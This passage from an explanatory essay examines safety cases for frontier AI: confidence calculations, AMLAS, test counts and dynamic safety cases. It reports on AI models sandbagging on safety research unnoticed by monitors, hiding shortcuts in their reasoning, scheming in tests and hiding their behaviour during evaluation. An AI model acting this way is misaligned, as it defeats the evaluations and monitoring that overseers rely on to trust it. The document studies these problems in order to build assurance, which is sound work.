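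That estimate can be very hard to make for AI. Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, applied Assurance 2.0 to the branch on novel attacks in the cyber template. In their hypothetical version, the developer claims it can detect a new kind of attack and take the model offline within seven days: one for detection, five for revising the safety case and one for the shutdown. One defeater is that some past novel attacks went undetected for many weeks. To accept this as a residual risk, the developer would have to estimate the harm from attacks that nobody has thought of yet. But the template relied on monitoring because nobody could assess such attacks in advance. Barrett and colleagues suggest arguing instead that society could withstand and recover from an attack, though they do not develop this argument.

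### Who raises the doubts

A notation can record a doubt about an argument only after someone has thought of it. Hobbs (2015) wrote in *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments* that research had shown that producing a safety case free of confirmation bias is extremely difficult or even impossible. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, has objected more broadly that safety cases harm reasoning about AI.

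Barrett and colleagues accept that a developer will reason towards the conclusion it wants. They compare the developer to a defence lawyer, whose one-sidedness does no harm because a prosecutor argues the other side. They recommend three rounds of criticism, by the team itself, by colleagues who did not work on the safety case, and by outsiders. They cite a case in which outside reviewers of a missile defence system found that it could launch by accident. One person involved attributed the discovery partly to the reviewers having no strong wish to confirm that the system was safe.

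The comparison with a court works only if the two sides have roughly equal resources and access to evidence. An AI company controls access to its model and to most of the test results, and it can spend far more on its argument than an outside critic can. Its team may work for months on a case that the critic has a week to review, using only a summary of the evidence.

Clymer and colleagues proposed a formal way to challenge a safety case in 2024. A regulator would review it alongside a "risk case", an argument that the system is too dangerous. Feakins and colleagues, at York, object that this gets the history of the idea wrong. They say that risk cases were meant to replace safety cases rather than accompany them, and that the UK Ministry of Defence rejected them. The correction is fair, but the ministry was considering a different proposal, so its decision is little evidence about whether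 reviewing the two together would work.

### How much a piece of evidence proves

Once the structure of an argument is sound, its strength depends on the evidence at the bottom. The obvious measure is the probability that the claim is true given the evidence. Bloomfield and Rushby warn that this can mislead, because a reader who was nearly certain beforehand will be nearly certain afterwards, even if the evidence was worthless. They discuss several measures of what the evidence itself contributes. One comes from I. J. Good, who developed it with Alan Turing while breaking codes in the Second World War:

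weight of evidence = log [ P(E | C) / P(E | not C) ]

P(E | C) is the probability of seeing the evidence E if the claim C is true, and P(E | not C) is the probability of seeing it if C is false.

Suppose the claim is "this model cannot carry out a serious cyberattack", and the evidence is that it failed a set of hacking tasks. Suppose also that a model without the ability would fail 95% of the time, while a model with it might still fail 40% of the time, because the testers failed to bring out what it could do or because it deliberately underperformed (sandbagging). Failure is then only about 2.4 times as likely if the claim is true as if it is false (0.95 / 0.40). A reader who began with even odds should now be about 70% confident in the claim. One who began at 90% should now be at about 96%, mostly because of what they already believed.

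If better elicitation means that a capable model would fail only 5% of the time, the ratio rises to 19, and the reader who began with even odds ends at 95% confidence. Repeating the same weak test adds much less, because whatever hid the ability the first time will probably hide it again. Bloomfield and Rushby therefore recommend diverse evidence, meaning evidence that the first result would not make likely if the claim were false. They don't insist on numbers. They mainly want assessors to think seriously about how likely the result would be if the claim were false.

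### Combining the parts

A safety case has many parts, and each brings some doubt. Bloomfield and Rushby give two ways to work out the confidence in a claim C from the confidence p in each of the n parts that support it:

Product: P(C) = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ

Sum of doubts: P(C) ≥ 1 − [(1 − p₁) + (1 − p₂) + … + (1 − pₙ)]

Multiplying the confidence in each part of an argument assumes that the parts are independent. Subtracting the sum of the doubts from one gives a lower limit on confidence in the whole argument. This limit holds even if the parts are not independent, although Barrett and colleagues list independence among its assumptions. Bloomfield and Rushby expect a reasonable estimate to lie between the two results, but it can also be higher than both, because parts that share a cause may be true or false together.

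Barrett and colleagues tried both methods on their seven-day claim. The claim has seven parts: three items of evidence, a side-claim for each, and a further side-claim that no time passes between the three activities. The last two columns of the table show the resulting confidence in the claim.

| Confidence in each part | Product | Sum of doubts |
|---|---|---|
| Made-up values from 60% to 90% | 17% | 0% |
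| 95% | 70% | 65% |
| 99.3% | 95% | 95% |

With the made-up values, the doubts add up to more than 1, so the lower limit on overall confidence is zero. To reach 95% overall, the developer needs about 99.3% confidence in every part. Barrett and colleagues doubt that anyone could be that sure about, for example, how quickly a company will notice a new kind of attack. A full safety case would need still higher confidence in each part, because this fragment is only a small piece of it.

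They caution that the result applies to an argument whose parts are independent and must all be true. Two different arguments for the same claim could support each other and raise total confidence. A developer could also be more confident in a less ambitious claim that includes a probability. The calculation treats the parts as necessary as well as sufficient, so it measures confidence that the argument holds. The claim could still be true if one part failed, for instance if detection took two days but revising the safety case took only three.

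Writing a probability into the claim doesn't remove the problem. Clymer and colleagues gave 0.1% as an example of an acceptable chance of catastrophe. Suppose a developer is 95% confident that the chance is below this limit. If the argument is wrong, it puts no upper bound on the risk, and the 5% chance that it is wrong is fifty times the 0.1% limit. Under the most pessimistic assumption, that catastrophe is certain if the argument is wrong, the overall chance is about 5%.

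Both methods also penalise thoroughness. If an argument rests on 256 items of evidence, each 99% certain, confidence in it is less than 10% by the product and zero by the sum of doubts. Bloomfield and Rushby reply that an argument with more steps usually has smaller and better-justified ones, which the formulas leave out. They let assessors adjust the results by hand, a practice that Barrett and colleagues call ad hoc and subjective. Bloomfield and Rushby trust the numbers mainly for comparisons. In the cyber example, answering the doubt about detection would raise the product from 17% to 25%, while answering the doubt about whether managers would order a shutdown would raise it only to 20%. The developer should probably look into detection first, even if none of the three figures means much by itself.

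Aircraft are much safer than such calculations would suggest. Bloomfield and Rushby attribute this partly to experience in service. If there is a 90% chance that a design has no dangerous fault, there is at least a 90% chance that it will never fail dangerously. Test flights then give enough extra confidence for a small fleet to fly for six months, and those six months justify a larger fleet for the next six. This approach requires operators to report every incident and regulators to act on the reports, and it is less useful against a danger that might appear only once, as a catastrophe.

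### Testing the calculations

In a 2016 NASA report, *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments*, Graydon and Holloway examined twelve ways of calculating confidence. Most used Bayesian networks, which link probabilities in a diagram, or Dempster–Shafer theory, which separates disbelief from uncertainty. They reproduced the inventors' own examples where they could, then changed the inputs to see whether the results still made sense. For nine of the twelve, they found a case with an implausible result. Two of the others had no worked example they could reproduce, and the last had an example that did not suit the test. Bloomfield and Rushby later wrote that all the methods had failed, which overstates the finding.

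Some of the failures were serious. Graydon and Holloway tested one technique on an argument that covered 21 hazards. When they replaced good evidence about one hazard with almost worthless evidence, the score for the top claim fell only from 0.80 to 0.77, which still counted as acceptable. When they relabelled 19 of the other hazards as a single hazard, without changing the system or what anyone knew about it, the score dropped to 0.08. In another technique, they cut confidence that the list of hazards was complete from 99.9% to 0.1%, and confidence that the system was safe fell from 90% to 86%.

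The product and the sum of doubts would pass the last of these tests, since one part with a confidence of 0.1% limits the whole result to 0.1% or less. They would do worse on relabelling. If an assessor who is 99% sure about one hazard splits it into 19 and gives each of them 99%, the product falls to 83%. Bloomfield and Rushby argue that their approach avoids some of these problems because they calculate confidence only for arguments already checked for soundness, but when they wrote, they had not yet tried it on Graydon and Holloway's examples.

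Practitioners are also sceptical of calculating confidence. Barrett and colleagues cite interviews with 19 of them, of whom 13 viewed it negatively and one positively. A common worry was that nobody can reliably turn a judgement about evidence into a single number.

Barrett and colleagues tried to make such numbers more consistent by asking 50 copies of a small 2024 language model, GPT-4o-mini, to estimate probabilities over several rounds. The estimates were 71% for the chance that cyber risks would outpace monitoring and 19% for the chance that a model would scheme its way past fine-tuning. They varied by only a few percentage points over ten repetitions. Graydon and Holloway had already explained that repeatability is not enough, because a method that always reports "medium confidence" is perfectly repeatable but measures nothing. They proposed checking whether systems with higher scores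 go on to have fewer accidents. That would take a large historical record, which is hard to compile because accidents are rare and most safety cases are confidential.

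## Whether the method fits systems that are trained rather than specified

Engineers developed GSN and CAE for systems whose designers had written down what each part should do. The press from the earlier example has drawings and a parts list, so an engineer can argue for the safety of one part at a time. Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026) argue in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* that this kind of argument is not enough for modern AI. A classical safety case, they write, shows that the system behaves as specified and that engineers have analysed all the hazards. A language model has no such specification. Its developer trains it on a large body of text to predict the next word or piece of a word, and finds out afterwards what else it has learned to do.

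Conventional safety cases already deal with uncertainty from failure probabilities, human operators and equipment that drifts from its original condition. The uncertainty that Lee and colleagues describe in AI has a different source and appears later, because a model may show a new ability when somebody fine-tunes it, gives it tools or words a request differently. There may also be no right answer to test against. Their case study is an AI system that evaluates bids for government contracts. Nobody has certified the human process that such a system replaces, so its developer may only be able to claim that the system does no worse than that process.

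### Arguing over data and over the setting

In *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* (2025), Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues at York address part of this problem with AMLAS, a method that treats the training data as the specification. Nobody can write a rule for which pixels make up a stop sign, so engineers supply labelled pictures. They must then argue in the safety case that the pictures are good enough for the purpose. AMLAS has six stages, each with its own GSN pattern, and the paper applies them to a self-driving car's sign detector.

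| Stage | Main claim | Stop-sign example |
|---|---|---|
| Scoping | The component meets its share of the car's safety requirements in a defined environment | It detects a stop sign on the planned path in 95% of video frames within 80 metres |
| Requirements | The requirements on the model are a valid translation of the safety requirements | It scores at least 0.90 on a measure of detection and location accuracy, including in rain, fog and glare |
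| Data | The data are relevant, complete, accurate and balanced | Engineers remove German signs that British roads don't have, and add synthetic images of heavy rain |
| Learning | The way engineers developed the model was adequate | A log records why they chose each model and training technique |
| Verification | The model meets its requirements on data that its developers did not use | A separate data set includes hard cases, such as partly hidden signs in fog and low light |
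| Deployment | The model still meets the safety requirements as part of the car | Engineers test the whole system |

AMLAS still starts from a written requirement. For example, a car must stop at stop signs, and only the rule that connects pixels to signs is left unspecified. Paterson and colleagues say they are mainly concerned with models of this kind, not with large language models. Nobody can list the conditions that a complete data set for a language model would have to cover. A sign detector can also only report signs, whereas the worry about a language model is mostly about abilities that no requirement mentions, and evidence that it meets every requirement would not show that it lacks them.

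York's wider proposal does include such models. Habli, Hawkins and colleagues (2025), in *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases*, connect four GSN modules, each with its own argument. (BIG stands for balanced, integrated and grounded.)

- The ethics module is at the top. Its central claim is that benefits, remaining risks and limits on people's autonomy are fairly distributed among everyone affected.
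- The system module supports it with the claim that the whole AI system is sufficiently safe throughout its life, both within its intended operating conditions and outside them. The argument goes through the hazards one by one, and a separate confidence argument covers whether the list is complete.
- The module for purpose-specific models uses AMLAS to argue that a model meets the requirements that the system module has given it.
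- The module for general-purpose models claims that the model's capabilities do not cause unacceptable outcomes. It adapts the four kinds of argument that Clymer and colleagues proposed, from inability to deference.

The links between modules let an engineer trace a hazard to a training decision. One of the paper's examples is a model that recommends treatment for sepsis, including doses of drugs that raise blood pressure. Sudden dose changes can harm patients, and the first version recommended them in 35% of cases, compared with 3% for clinicians treating the same patients. The researchers gave the model information about the relative change in dose and retrained it with an objective that penalized large dose changes, which reduced the rate to 8%. That is still more than twice the clinicians' rate, but the example shows that engineers can design for safety in a trained system if they know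 which hazard to train against.

Habli and colleagues concede that designing a frontier model for safety is perhaps one of the hardest aims, given how developers make these models. They suggest designing for safety in how people use the model instead. This could work for a hospital that uses a language model to summarise patient notes, because the hospital can define the task, list the hazards and decide who checks the output. It helps the developer of a public chatbot less, because that developer has to rely mainly on the general-purpose module, where the objection that the model is trained rather than specified still applies in full.

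### How many tests a low risk needs

If a developer cannot argue from a design, the obvious alternative is to test the model many times. Suppose it fails with probability p on each use, and testers run n independent trials that represent real use. The chance of seeing no failures is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on p is the value at which that chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. After 300 trials without a failure, testers can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below 1%. That would be enough for one of the sign detector's requirements, that fewer than 1% of frames produce a report of a non-existent stop sign.

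Limits on catastrophic risk are much stricter. Clymer and colleagues' example was a 0.1% chance of catastrophe over a whole deployment. If the deployment consists of a million independent and equally risky uses, each can carry a risk of at most one in a billion, and the developer needs about three billion trials without a failure. At one trial per second, a single copy of the model would take 95 years. A thousand copies would take about five weeks, so running time may not be the main obstacle. Somebody also has to check the outcome of every trial, and the trials have to resemble what users will do, including the few who will try hard to cause harm. A popular model would also have far more than a million uses, and a billion uses would require three trillion trials.

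This calculation applies to a developer whose only evidence is a count of clean trials. A margin of safety adds a different kind of evidence, because a model that fails even much easier versions of a dangerous task probably won't do the dangerous one on the billionth attempt. However, the margin doesn't give a numerical estimate of the risk, and a developer whose model passes the easier tasks has no such margin.

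Other parts of the system can also reduce how safe the model itself must be shown to be. Habli and colleagues give the example of a drone whose AI keeps it stable in flight, with a monitor that blocks unexpectedly large commands to the propellers. Suppose a monitor stops all but one in 1,000 of a model's dangerous outputs. The model may then produce one dangerous output per million uses instead of one per billion. Showing this takes three million trials of the model without a dangerous output, plus 3,000 in which the monitor catches one.

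The saving depends on the monitor catching real failures as reliably as it caught those in the test. An attacker who looks for requests that get past both the model and the monitor makes this less likely. The sign detector has a similar weakness even without an attacker. If it misses 5% of frames at random, it will almost never miss a sign in ten frames in a row. But if a branch covers the sign, the detector may miss it in every frame.

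Mathematical proof is another source of evidence. Paterson and colleagues describe a tool that can prove, for each picture in the verification set, that fog below a certain density does not change the model's answer. They add that such proofs do not yet scale to many networks used in industry, and frontier models are far larger than a sign detector. Feakins and colleagues also expect formal proof to be difficult for general-purpose models.

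### Whether a model behaves the same way when tested

Even three billion clean trials would provide little evidence about a model that behaved differently in use. In 2024, Goemans and colleagues called sandbagging hypothetical and thought that models at the time were very unlikely to be capable of it. Later evidence makes that harder to assume. OpenAI's *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (November 2026) reported that one of the company's models had done worse work on some safety research without disclosing it, and that the company's monitors had mostly missed this. Google's *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (October 2026) described a training run in which accidentally penalizing a model's written reasoning led it to discuss its shortcuts less openly and take more of them without mentioning them.

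OpenAI's finding weakens the cyber template's linked claims that the model did not sandbag (C8.2) and that the test brought out its abilities (C7.x). The finding concerned research tasks, so it does not show that any model has deliberately failed a hacking test. Still, covert underperformance is no longer merely hypothetical, so a developer needs evidence for C8.2.

The template's main evidence for C8.2 is fine-tuning on examples of successful work. Goemans and colleagues argued that a model could hide an ability from fine-tuning only if its capabilities had jumped suddenly, and that trends across a family of models would give some warning. They also noted that fine-tuning might fail for ordinary reasons, such as poor examples. They considered sandbagging less relevant to a safety case limited to misuse. But if a model underperforms in a test for any reason, and an attacker later gets its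 full ability, the claim about misuse is still false.

Google's finding weakens claims that rest on reading what a model writes. In the template, an independent review of test transcripts is one item of evidence for adequate elicitation. In a trustworthiness argument, a developer might cite the model's reasoning as evidence that it follows the rules. A developer making either argument would also need to claim that training had not taught the model to leave things out. Training records could provide some of the evidence for that claim by showing whether anyone had penalised the reasoning.

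Habli and colleagues count a model's ability to hide its behaviour during tests among the capabilities that are worrying in any setting. They want developers first to ensure, with high confidence, that models don't do this, and then to assess the risk of a particular use once they know the setting. This order is sensible, but much of that confidence would have to come from tests in which a model could also hide its behaviour.

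### When the model or its use changes

Aircraft software stays fixed after certification, as Lee and colleagues point out, while AI developers keep retraining their models and giving them new tools. Many companies also build products on a model that another company maintains. If the supplier updates the model without notice, the product's safety case contains test results for a model that is no longer in use.

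Cârlan and colleagues proposed "dynamic safety cases" in 2024 to deal with this. According to Lee and colleagues, the idea is to connect claims to live measurements, called safety performance indicators, and to revise the safety case with a partly automated system when the AI system changes. Cârlan and colleagues demonstrated it on a template for cyber risk. A developer might, for example, claim that a classifier stops at least 99% of dangerous requests and connect the claim to a weekly test with newly collected attacks. If the result drops to 97%, the test no longer supports the claim, and the developer has to review every claim that depends on it.

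Some claims are easier to support with measurements than others. Habli and colleagues observe that an image classifier's accuracy is difficult to measure while it is in use, because no correct answers are available to compare with its output. The same is true of a classifier that screens requests to a language model. The developer can count the requests it blocks, but not the dangerous ones that nobody notices. The weekly test avoids this problem by using requests the developer already knows are dangerous, so it measures performance only against known attacks.

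An episode at OpenAI shows why monitoring after testing is necessary and how it can work. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model that the company trained to work on long tasks and released to a limited group of its own staff, who saw new kinds of failure that the existing tests had not caught. OpenAI paused access, built new tests from the failures, added monitoring that follows each task from start to finish, improved the model's training, and gave users more control. It then restored limited access.

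In a safety case, the failures would have been defeaters for any claim that the original tests were adequate, and the new tests would support a revised claim. This process depends on a failure appearing in limited use before it does serious damage, and on the developer being able to withdraw the model. A model with public weights therefore needs a safety case with more foresight from the start, as Goemans and colleagues note. One question Buhl and colleagues listed for further research is when and how to update a safety case after release.

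### What AI researchers left out

Feakins and colleagues think many of these difficulties come from using only part of the method. In their view, AI researchers borrowed the name, basic idea and good reputation of safety cases but left out much of the practice. Safety engineers begin by defining the system and identifying its hazards. They eliminate the hazards they can, reduce the risk from the others, and record each one in a hazard log. A named person then decides whether to accept the remaining risk. This work continues from the system's design until its retirement, and the safety case develops from it.

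Most safety cases for frontier AI start after training. Feakins and colleagues object that these cases treat a model as safe because its developer could not find anything wrong with it. They contrast this with aerospace, where manufacturers test for bird strikes, but an aircraft is safe because of engineering decisions made throughout its development. The criticism of scope is fair, and Clymer and colleagues, whom they criticise, had partly conceded it. They wrote that their framework dealt specifically with deployment decisions, though developers could adapt it to training decisions.

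Their advice on extreme risks is less convincing. They note that the severity of human extinction seems infinite, so even a negligible probability of it gives an infinite risk. They propose to solve this with the British principle that risks should be as low as reasonably practicable. But the York pattern for that principle applies it only to risks that are already tolerable, so the developer would still have to show that the risk of extinction is tolerable.

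Feakins and colleagues illustrate their approach with a GSN argument whose top goal is that a frontier AI system does not lead to catastrophic impact in its operational context. Their strategy is to argue over identified hazardous events, with a confidence argument that the list is complete and relevant. They develop the argument for two events, deceptive alignment, in which a model appears to share its developer's aims while pursuing others, and output that would help somebody make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. For each event, they use separate goals to claim that the developer has put sufficient controls in place during development, at deployment and after deployment.

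For weapons-related output, the evidence includes filtering dangerous material from the training data, further training to limit the model's outputs, monitoring of those outputs, and checks on who may use the model. For deceptive alignment, it includes training that makes the model's written reasoning more faithful to how it reaches its answers, studies of its internal workings, and monitoring for unfaithful reasoning in use. Feakins and colleagues leave the results as placeholders, such as an "X%" decrease in harmful outputs compared with earlier models.

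Filtering the data partly answers the objection about specification, because it is a recorded decision that addresses a known hazard before training begins. But an AI developer still has to test a model to find out which abilities it has after filtering, whereas an aerospace engineer can usually calculate how a thicker blade will affect an engine's strength. The record shows that the developer took care, but the developer still needs the percentage from the tests to show that the filter worked. Neither the record nor the tests cover an ability that nobody had listed as a hazard.

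The percentages are also far from the level that a limit on catastrophic risk would require. Feakins and colleagues cite work by OpenAI and Apollo Research that reduced scheming in tests from over 10% to under 1%. A rate of 1% is ten million times the earlier figure of one in a billion. Most scheming in a test would not lead to a catastrophe, so the two figures measure different things, but the developer would have to argue for a very large difference between them.

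Much of the evidence on deceptive alignment depends on how the model behaves under test or on what it writes about its reasoning, so it has the weakness that the OpenAI and Google findings exposed. The studies of internal workings are a partial exception. In the example, they are meant to detect when a model recognises that it is being tested, which would address the problem directly if the technique were reliable. The checks on users avoid the problem altogether, because they work the same way whatever the model does. They can keep dangerous output from people who fail them, but they do not protect against a model that pursues its own aims.
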